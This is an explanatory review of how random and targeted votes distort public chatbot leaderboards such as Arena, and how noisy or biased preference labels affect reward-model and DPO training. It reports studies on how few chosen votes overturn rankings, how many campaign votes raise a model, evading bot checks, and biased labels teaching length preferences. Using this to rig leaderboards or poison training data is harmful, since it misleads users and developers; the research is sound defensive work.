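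| Removing outlying votes | Catches some wrong guesses | Catches many if they are a minority | Catches votes that clash with a clear majority |
| Removing false links | Little use if votes are scattered | Little use if votes are scattered | Works if few of each item's links are false |
| Vote caps | Limits heavy voters | Limits heavy voters | Works until the voter gets more accounts |
| Regularization | Helps items with few votes | Helps items with few votes | Little effect on large campaigns |

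## Random and targeted votes on public chatbot leaderboards

Public chatbot leaderboards rank AI models by the votes of anyone who visits the site. On a large leaderboard, random votes mostly cancel out, though they shrink the gaps between models' scores. Votes meant to help one model add up, and a few hundred can raise it several places. When two models are almost tied for first, two or three votes can decide which one leads.

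### How Arena turns votes into scores

The best-known of these leaderboards, Arena, started in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, which was renamed Arena in early 2026. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed AI models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made before the names appear count towards the ranking, and visitors may vote as often as they like.

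Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It reports the results on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A Bradley-Terry rating gap of 1 is therefore about 174 points, and a model that leads another by 10 points should win 51.4% of their comparisons.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original system, which included an active sampler that favoured the pairs where one more vote would most reduce uncertainty. The current policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is simpler. Publicly available models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it. An earlier version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentioned extra sampling of new and leading models as an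 example of such an adjustment.

Uneven sampling would normally give common pairs more influence on the fit. Arena corrects for this by giving less weight to votes from more common types of comparison. The correction widens the confidence intervals and makes a bad vote on a rarely compared pair count for more than a bad vote on a common one.

### What Arena filters out

Arena's rating model has no parameter for visitor reliability, so Arena relies on removing suspicious votes before fitting it. Chiang and colleagues proposed a test, which they called a first step, that compares the votes from one IP address with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. The test will eventually flag someone who keeps choosing models that most people reject.

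Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several later changes:

- In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and its filter for prompts that try to make a model reveal its name, which account for less than 4%.
- In September 2025, it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. The aim was to exclude people whose votes don't depend on the quality of the answers.
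- In January 2026, it started applying its filters more consistently across all votes. The rankings changed little.
- In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons. These voters favoured the model on the left, and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias.

The September filter is aimed most directly at random annotators, but Arena doesn't say how many votes it removes. The position correction resembles FactorBT's, but it estimates a single bias for all these voters instead of one for each person.

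Filters of this kind can miss automated votes. In October 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal got automated votes past the site's bot checks, submitting only ties so as not to favour any model (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024). Other leaderboards publish different safeguards. TTS Arena, which ranks text-to-speech systems, gives each vote a risk score and excludes the high-risk ones. It also searches past votes for groups of accounts that favour the same model, then recalculates the ratings without their votes.

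### Replacing real votes with random ones

Zhao, Rush and Goyal ran the first direct test of random votes on Arena's data. They took about 55,000 published votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones. They tracked three models, and in a separate test they replaced votes with ones that favoured the model being tracked. The table shows each model's rank.

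| Model | Original | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random | 10% in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 | 28 |

With 10% random votes, Mistral-7b fell five places, Llama-2-13b rose five, and Llama-2-7b didn't move. Llama-2-13b fell two places with 5% random votes, so its moves don't follow a trend and look like chance.

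The results come from one set of random votes at each level, so they are weak evidence of the typical shift. Repeating the replacement many times would show whether a shift of five places is unusual. Zhao, Rush and Goyal also point out that how often a model appears affects how easily it moves, and that these three together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes. That share may not be low, since three average models would appear in about 9% of votes with 64 models and two in every comparison.

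### Why chosen votes do so much more

An average model in this dataset has about 1,800 votes. If 10% of them become random, about half of those 180 votes keep their original result by chance and around 90 change. For a model in the middle of the table, some losses become wins and some wins become losses, and the two numbers typically differ by about √90, or 9 to 10 votes. That difference changes the model's win rate by about half a percentage point and its score by about 4 points.

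Now suppose all 180 votes go to the model. Half of them would have been wins anyway, so 90 losses become wins. The model's win rate rises from 50% to 55% and its score by about 35 points. The same number of votes moves the score about nine times as far, because none of the changes cancel.

The difference between random and targeted votes grows with the number of votes. If the model had 180,000 votes, making 10% of them random would typically shift its score by 0.4 points, but casting 10% of them in its favour would still add 35. Collecting more votes therefore protects a ranking against random votes, but not against targeted votes that make up a fixed share of the total.

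Random votes shrink the gaps between ratings, as in the mixture formula, and this is their one effect that doesn't cancel out. If 10% of votes are random, a true lead of 100 points becomes about 90.

### Two votes can change first place

Later studies measured how few votes could change the ranking if the most influential ones were picked. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models' ratings, removed the votes with the largest effects, and refitted the ratings to check the result. In the Chatbot Arena data, removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

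In both decisive votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually strong effect on Bradley-Terry ratings, but removing two of them would raise the score of a model with an average number of votes by only about 1 point. The effect should be smaller for GPT-4-1106-preview, which had taken part in more comparisons than any other model, so the top two models must have had almost identical scores.

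These are worst cases. There are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from this dataset, so two votes dropped at random would almost never be that particular pair.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, May 2026) extended the analysis to added or reversed votes. The table shows how many votes each study had to change to replace the top item.

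| Dataset | Votes | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | About 29,800 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

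The true minimum could be lower than any of these numbers, because neither search tries every combination. On WebDev Arena, which compares how well models build websites, the second study removed ten times as many votes as the first to get the same result.

MT-Bench was much less sensitive than the arenas. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and carefully designed questions may be the reason. It also has only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider. The basketball results were about as sensitive as the Chatbot Arena votes even though they don't depend on annotators' opinions, so the top of a ranking can be fragile without any bad annotators.

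Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing random votes in the Chatbot Arena data changed the ranking much less than reversing carefully chosen ones. When they reversed 30 carefully chosen votes, Kendall's tau between the new and original rankings fell to about 0.985, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Reversing 30 random votes left tau close to 1.

Rankings also depend on which models are included. Removing one well-connected model, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, changed the ranks of 28 others, one by ten places. Arena regularly retires models but keeps their old votes in the calculation, which should avoid most of this disruption.

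### A change of rank can mean very little

How easily a model's rank changes depends on how close the neighbouring scores are. In example scores that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* gives from votes released in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 is fourth with 1,079.4 points and chatgpt-4o-latest is fifth with 1,078.1. The difference implies that people would prefer o3 to chatgpt-4o-latest 50.2% of the time. Using only direct votes between the two models, it would take about 300,000 votes for a lead that small to reach two standard errors.

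The tenth-placed model, gemini-2.5-flash, is six places and 18 points below o3, yet people would still prefer it to o3 about 47% of the time. Neighbours in this part of the table are 3 points apart on average, so the 4-point shift that random votes typically caused in the earlier example could easily swap two of them, though a user choosing between them would hardly notice the difference.

Models further down the leaderboard may have even closer scores. *Leaderboard Hacking* found in November 2026 that the easiest models to move by targeted voting were those just below a cluster of others with slightly higher scores. A large jump in rank can therefore come from a small change in rating, so the number of places a model moves doesn't by itself show how much bad votes have changed the ratings.

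### What the confidence intervals leave out

Arena displays a confidence interval for each score and the range of ranks that the intervals allow. In the July 2025 example, o3's 95% interval runs from about 1,073 to 1,086 and overlaps with those of the next five models. Treating all six as tied would be better than ranking them fourth to ninth.

Arena's confidence intervals show how much the scores would vary if it collected another sample of votes in the same way. Chiang and colleagues use a formula that remains valid in large samples even if the votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. But the intervals are then for the ratings that best fit the whole crowd's votes, including the bad ones.

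Suppose two models have a true gap of 100 points, 10% of votes are random, and each score has the same standard error as o3's. The estimated gap would be about 90, with a 95% interval from about 80 to 99. The interval would probably exclude the true gap. Such intervals also can't show whether a campaign has raised one model's score. Oyarhoseini and colleagues say their own intervals don't fully capture annotation noise, bias shared by judges, or dependence between votes on the same prompt.

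Intervals still make a ranking harder to overturn. In one test, Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the lower-ranked of two neighbours in the ranking to move far enough ahead that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average as reversing their order. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 12 reversed votes instead of one.

Twelve is surprisingly few, because two models with an average number of votes would need about 40 reversals. Either one of the models in this case had far fewer votes than average, or the study's approximate intervals were too narrow. Huang and colleagues also found cases where a model was no longer the only one ranked first after a small share of votes was removed, even when ranks were based on intervals.

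### Larger voting campaigns

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, written with Arena's developers in 2025, used 1.7 million real votes to simulate targeted voting. Moving one of the top five models by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, but moving the lowest-ranked model in the test up four places took only 381, because models near the bottom had fewer votes. At the time, Arena knew of no real attempts to manipulate its ranking.

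*Leaderboard Hacking* used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 targeted votes raised 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places, and some by as many as 20. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. Combining two other forms of manipulation, which don't require false votes, raised one model by 45 places.

The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, as the calculation above suggests. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2% of the total would now be over 100,000. Its specialised leaderboards are much smaller, so fewer votes are needed to change their rankings. Giving less weight to wins by weaker models when fitting the ratings reduced the largest gain from one type of manipulation from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

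### Could Arena estimate each visitor's reliability?

The published figures suggest that most Chatbot Arena visitors vote too rarely to reach even the lower of the earlier break-even estimates, about 15 votes per annotator. By January 2024, the site had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, or about 2.7 each. With that average, no more than 12% of users can have voted 15 or more times.

More recent data don't show clearly how many votes each person casts. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes 140,000 votes collected between April and July 2025. About 70% were the first vote in their session, which implies an average of roughly 1.4 votes per session, although one session had at least 118. The main fields LMArena lists for the dataset include a session ID but no visitor ID, so outside researchers can't easily tell whether two sessions came from the same person.

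So few votes make it hard to spot even someone who is guessing. Suppose 90,000 honest visitors each judge three pairs, and in each pair 70% of people prefer the same model. About 2,400 of the visitors would choose the less popular model all three times. A filter strict enough to catch a guesser after three votes would also remove many honest visitors with unusual tastes or questions.

A reliability model could do more with regular voters. If 12% of users had cast 15 votes each and everyone else one, the regulars would account for two thirds of all votes. Their carelessness would also do the most harm. Arena's anomaly filter already works like a simple reliability model that gives each user a weight of 0 or 1.

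*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reliability model for chatbot arenas. As in the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model, the rating gap is multiplied by an ability parameter for each annotator. The method sets aside votes from annotators who have cast too few, but can restore them once those annotators have cast enough. It then warns or excludes annotators whose estimated ability is too low. To avoid the mirror solution, it assumes that most annotators vote responsibly.

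Liu and colleagues report that, in simulations with disrupted annotators, the model's scores were 30% as inconsistent as those from traditional Elo. Traditional Elo updates the scores after each vote, so its results depend on the order of the votes. Arena had already replaced it with a Bradley-Terry fit, which doesn't depend on vote order. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much Arena would gain from estimating annotator reliability.

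Visitors who return under a new identity are harder to deal with. If the model treats newcomers as reliable, someone with a bad record can start again with a clean one. If it excludes their votes until they have voted 15 times, it loses most of the honest visitors, and the remaining voters may have different tastes from the public.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* recommends requiring people to log in, capping votes, and checking for unusual voting patterns. Requiring a login would make new identities more expensive, so the caps would be harder to get around. In the paper's tests, the checks caught crude attempts at manipulation, but a more careful voter could avoid them. The paper also warns that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

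## Limits for human feedback used to train language models

AI developers use pairwise votes to train chatbots as well as to rank them. Random votes have much the same effect on training as on ratings. They weaken the preferences the model learns but mostly don't reverse them. Errors that depend on a feature of the responses, such as length, do more lasting harm because the model learns them along with the real preferences. These errors are also hard to find, because the data often contain only one vote per pair and no record of who cast it.

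### One vote on each pair

Typically, a language model writes two responses to a prompt and an annotator picks the better one. Developers use many such votes to train a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. They then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. For each vote, the reward model's training loss is

−log(1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))),

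where s₁ is the score of the chosen response and s₂ is the score of the rejected one. This is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed and with scores in place of ratings.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward-model training data with leaderboard data. Chatbot Arena compared 130 models in 1.7 million votes, so the average model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons. In reward-model data, each response usually takes part in one. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, used in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), has 160,800 training pairs. If no response appears twice, its comparison graph has 321,600 responses in 160,800 disconnected pairs.

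A plain Bradley-Terry fit is useless on a comparison graph in which nothing links one pair to another. Robust ranking methods fail there too, because the graph has no loops to reveal an inconsistent vote and no majorities to outweigh a bad one.

A reward model avoids this problem by computing scores from features that many responses share. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contrast a response that answers the question with one that avoids it, and faithful annotators prefer the answer 88% of the time. Each pair has only one vote, but all 1,000 votes help determine how much answering the question adds to a response's score. That amount should be close to 2 if the votes are faithful and close to 1.42 if 20% are random, the same as for a single pair with 1,000 votes.

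The model tolerates bad votes because it generalises across similar examples, so it tolerates them least where such examples are few. If only five pairs involve a particular medical error, three careless votes can teach the model to prefer the error. A large network trained for too long can also memorise wrong labels. Sun and colleagues prove that the gaps between scores approach the true gaps as votes accumulate, but they assume that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network's inputs contain everything that determines quality.

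### Smaller gaps, similar accuracy

Wrong labels limit the gap between two scores just as they limit the gap between two ratings. If 10% of labels are wrong, the average loss on an obvious pair is lowest at a gap of 2.20. At that gap, each wrong label acts to narrow the gap nine times as strongly as each correct label acts to widen it, but correct labels are nine times as common, so the two effects cancel.

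| Labels flipped | Largest gap the model should learn | Lowest average loss on obvious pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 0 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69. Pairs of nearly equal responses raise the loss just as bad labels do, so a high loss doesn't prove that the labels are bad.

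Sun and colleagues point out that the size of the score gaps doesn't matter if developers use the scores only to pick the best of several responses. It does matter in reinforcement learning, where developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from the starting model. Halving every score gap has the same effect as doubling that penalty, so the chatbot learns less from the feedback. Developers could reduce the penalty to compensate, but wrong labels shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so no single reduction corrects for all of them.

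Wu measured the effect by swapping 10% to 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and training two reward models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The smaller model's average score gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's when about 33% were. The mixture formula predicts that small gaps halve at 25%, which is between the two results.

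Accuracy fell only slightly when Wu swapped labels. On 8,552 test pairs, the smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the swaps. The swaps also added to existing errors, since the researchers who created the dataset agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The average score rose by 0.335 when the reward model doing the picking was trained on the original labels, but hardly at all when it was trained with half the labels swapped. The reward model trained on swapped labels still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so its scores did not reveal the problem.

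Other experiments show a similarly gradual decline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 0.843 without added noise to 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50%, and 0.532 when all labels were random. As the random share rose from 25% to 50%, accuracy fell by 10 points on reasoning questions but by less than one point on safety questions. In simulations for *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), decisions based on the learned rewards got steadily worse as the share of pairs with near-random labels rose from 10% to 80%.

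### Errors the model learns

Suppose that length has nothing to do with quality, but 20% of annotators always pick the longer response. When two responses are equally good, the longer one gets 60% of the votes, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.41 higher. If those annotators had chosen at random instead, the difference would be zero. Training the chatbot on these scores can amplify the error, because adding words is an easy way to raise them.

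If the platform randomises the sides, votes from annotators who favour one side add random noise to the reward model's training data. But if the platform always shows a newer chatbot's responses on the left, an annotator who always clicks left votes for that chatbot every time, and the reward model learns to score the chatbot's style higher.

A low overall error rate offers little protection when the errors are concentrated in one kind of example. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) splits the training loss into a part from correct labels and a part from wrong ones, each weighted by how common those labels are for that kind of example. If most votes on some kind of response are wrong, the model learns the wrong preference there, however accurate the rest of the data are. A mistake in data processing can have the same effect as a biased annotator. Wu describes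 a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by inspecting the data months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

Random errors can also make a model rely more on length. Wu swapped labels without regard to length, but the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. When half were swapped, so that the labels contained no information, the rank correlation was 0.39. A network may default to scoring by length when it has little else to learn from.

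Wu also swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the close pairs removed nearly all of what the models had learned, while swapping the clear ones did much less damage. This is hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the label on a close pair is nearly random, so reversing it should lose little. If other studies find the same result, careless votes on close pairs matter more than Bradley-Terry predicts.

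### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

Several methods adjust the loss instead of trying to clean the data. Most tests of them use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. If a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, the corrected loss proposed by Chowdhury and colleagues, known as rDPO, is

[(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε).

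The first L is the ordinary loss, and the second is the loss with the label reversed. Averaged over random label flips, the formula equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the formula reduces to ordinary DPO when ε is 0 and breaks down at 0.5, where the labels contain no information. An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the two terms instead of subtracting one from the other, which stops the model from becoming too confident in any label.

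Two newer methods assess each label separately. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares the model's predicted gap for each pair with the average gap and, depending on the result, mostly keeps the label, reverses it, or treats the pair as a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses Crowd-BT's formula with a separate reliability for every vote instead of every annotator. This method, RW-DPO, leaves most votes at full reliability and lowers a vote's reliability only when the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label. Like Crowd-BT, RW-DPO has a mirror solution, so training starts from an ordinary fit to try to avoid it.

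Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They supplied the true flip rate to rDPO and cDPO. The table shows how often each version's responses beat those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
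| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Ordinary DPO got steadily worse, and rDPO only partly corrected this. cDPO did worse than ordinary DPO, probably because it shrinks gaps that the flipped labels have already shrunk. With 30% of labels flipped, small gaps shrink to 40% of their true size, and smoothing at the same rate would reduce them to 16%.

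PLC-DPO and RW-DPO hardly declined. Both may owe much of their success to preventing the model from fitting any label too closely. Finding the flipped labels can't be the main reason, because both also beat ordinary DPO when Luo and colleagues hadn't flipped any labels. When they had, PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. Cho and colleagues, however, found in their own test, with 20% of labels flipped, that PLC-DPO gave a flipped label a higher flip weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. RW-DPO did better than chance in Luo and colleagues' test, but it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct.

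The test is also limited as evidence about human feedback, because UltraFeedback's labels come from AI ratings and another reward model judged which responses were better. If the ratings and that reward model share a bias, the win rates won't show it.

Knowing the error rate doesn't help with errors that depend on a feature. In a simpler simulation, Luo and colleagues estimated weights for how much each of several features affects preferences, with 10% to 40% of labels flipped. They measured the angle between the estimated and true weights. With random flips, the average angle was 22 degrees for both ordinary DPO and rDPO. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature, it was 34 degrees for both. rDPO reduced the overall error in both cases by restoring the size of the weights, but it didn't change which features the model favoured.

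*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a flip probability for each pair from the pair's features. Luo and colleagues point out that this recovers the true preferences only if the model of flipping is correct. That assumption is hard to check from votes alone, because annotators who lazily pick the longer response produce the same votes as annotators who prefer detail.

Even with a perfect reward model, analysts couldn't identify which individual votes were flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that if a vote is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test for flipping is wrong 27% of the time on a pair with a true reward gap of 1. If only 20% of votes are flipped, a vote that contradicts that gap still has a 60% chance of being an honest vote for the weaker response. Forty such votes from the same person would be much stronger evidence of flipping, but analysts can combine them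 only if they know who cast each vote.

### Spam and honest disagreement

Careful annotators can disagree so much that their ratings look like guesses. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students unlimited time to evaluate responses to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students rated responses from four pairs of models on five criteria, including reasoning and writing style. The researchers measured the students' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The highest of the 20 values was 0.27, 15 were below 0.10, and five were negative.

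Some of this disagreement may arise because the responses were about equally good. Sun and colleagues give an example in which two responses from the same model differ so little that annotators pick the better one only 67% of the time. The same annotators would be right 84% of the time if the variance in quality were ten times as large. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses to different prompts, which would usually widen the gap in quality but would be a less natural comparison for annotators to make.

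A filter that removes people who disagree with the majority can therefore remove the wrong people. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the spammers. In the first, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. In the second, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by three common measures of reliability and removed those with the lowest scores.

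On the harmful-language ratings, the filters classified annotators most accurately when they removed only 2% to 4% of them, even though 15% were spammers. On the survey, no filter did better than keeping everyone. Under every method, removing more than about 5% of annotators eventually moved the average answers away from those of the genuine annotators. It usually also reduced the variety of opinions.

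Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, but the filters were better at detecting random answers. Someone who always gives the most common answer can agree with the majority more often than a thoughtful person with unusual views.

Pairwise votes should make repeated clicking easier to detect, because a record of which side each response appeared on shows the pattern immediately.

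However, released datasets often omit this kind of information. Each HH-RLHF pair consists of a chosen and a rejected response. The Chatbot Arena release that Zhao and colleagues used contains the prompts, responses, model names and votes. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 annotation datasets and could use only two, because most lacked verified spammers or had lost the spammers' answers. Some datasets do keep several people's votes, including MultiPref, on which Cho and colleagues checked their method. The average weight the method gave to a tie rose from 0.081 for unanimous pairs to 0.100 for pairs that most people called a tie. This increase is in the right direction but too small to identify disputed pairs reliably.

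### Annotators who ask an AI

A worker who pastes the two responses into a chatbot and copies its choice is submitting the chatbot's preference rather than a guess or a human preference. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers produced by AI. They also cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific admitted using AI for open-ended questions. The rate for pairwise votes could be much lower, because clicking takes less effort than writing.

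AI use is also harder to detect in votes. The researchers in the survey mostly recognised it by writing style or unusually fast answers, but a vote contains no writing, and asking a chatbot may take as long as skimming two responses.

Filters based on agreement may even favour workers who copy an AI's answers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers labelled texts using the same instructions as AI models. The crowdworkers agreed with human coders less than the AI models did, so a worker who copied could look better than average. Copying may improve the labels in a factual task, but in preference data it replaces people's preferences with those of an existing model.

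The larger danger is that many workers use the same AI and so make the same mistakes. Suppose workers who judge for themselves pick the shorter of two responses 60% of the time, but 30% of workers copy an AI that always picks the longer one. The shorter response then gets 42% of the votes, and the reward model learns to score longer responses higher. Asking five workers about each pair instead of one doesn't help. A reliability model could make matters worse by rating the AI users as the most reliable workers, since they always side with the majority while the others do so only 40% of the time.

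Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to find workers who copy AI answers. They get an AI's answers to some of the questions, then check whether workers' answers still agree with each other after accounting for the AI's. Workers who make their own judgements should share information that the AI's answers don't contain, while workers who copy the AI should not. In tests on real crowdsourced labels, the method detected low-effort cheating. It needs several workers to answer the same questions, so it can't be used on datasets with one vote per pair.

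People may also deliberately submit false votes to change a model's behaviour. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) proposes a repair method that relies on many comparisons among the same responses.

### Collecting data that can be checked

The easiest improvement is to store an annotator code with every vote, along with the side each response appeared on, the time taken and the models that wrote the responses. Reliability models such as the one by Shejole and colleagues can't run without annotator codes. The codes also let a developer train a reward model on everyone else's votes and check how often each annotator disagrees with it on pairs where it scores the two responses very differently. If the models that wrote the responses are recorded, the developer can also check how each annotator ranks them, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. People who disagree about single responses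 tend to agree more about which models are better overall, so an annotator whose ranking looks random is more likely to be careless.

A few pairs should go to several annotators. Suppose a project collects 100,000 votes from 500 people. If it gets three votes on each of 5,000 pairs and one vote on each of the others, it covers 90,000 distinct pairs instead of 100,000. Each person then casts an average of 30 votes on shared pairs, which is within the range of 15 to 51 given earlier for a reliability estimate to become useful. The shared pairs also show how often people disagree and make the test by Zhang and colleagues possible. Repeating every pair would reduce the number of distinct pairs further, and a reward model needs many different examples.

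The project should also include some pairs with known answers. Shejole and colleagues say this is the default on many crowdsourcing platforms but can be costly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four test questions, chosen because annotators in an earlier round had strongly agreed on them. Someone guessing would get all four pairwise questions right 6% of the time, while a faithful annotator would do so about 93% of the time if each pair had a true gap of 4.

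Easy check questions won't catch people who copy a capable AI, or people who pick the longer response when it is usually the correct one. Some of the pairs with known answers should therefore have a short correct response and a long wrong one, and some should appear twice with the sides reversed. Written explanations can be an unreliable check. Wu asked 50 people to justify their choices, but sometimes told them they had chosen the response they had rejected. They didn't notice the switch in 91% of the 200 cases, and many wrote plausible reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

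Finally, no one person should supply a large share of the votes. If someone who always picks the longer response casts 10% of the votes and everyone else ignores length, the model learns to add 0.20 to the score of the longer response in each pair. Capping each person's share at 1% reduces that to 0.02. In a project with 100,000 votes, the cap still allows 1,000 votes per person, which is more than enough to estimate reliability. But a cap doesn't help if hundreds of people copy the same AI's choices.

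When a project removes annotators, the results of Fleisig and colleagues support removing only the clearest cases, fewer than 5% of annotators, unless there is other evidence such as failed test questions. Keeping the removed votes in a separate file would let other researchers check those decisions and give them examples of real spam, which most public datasets lack.
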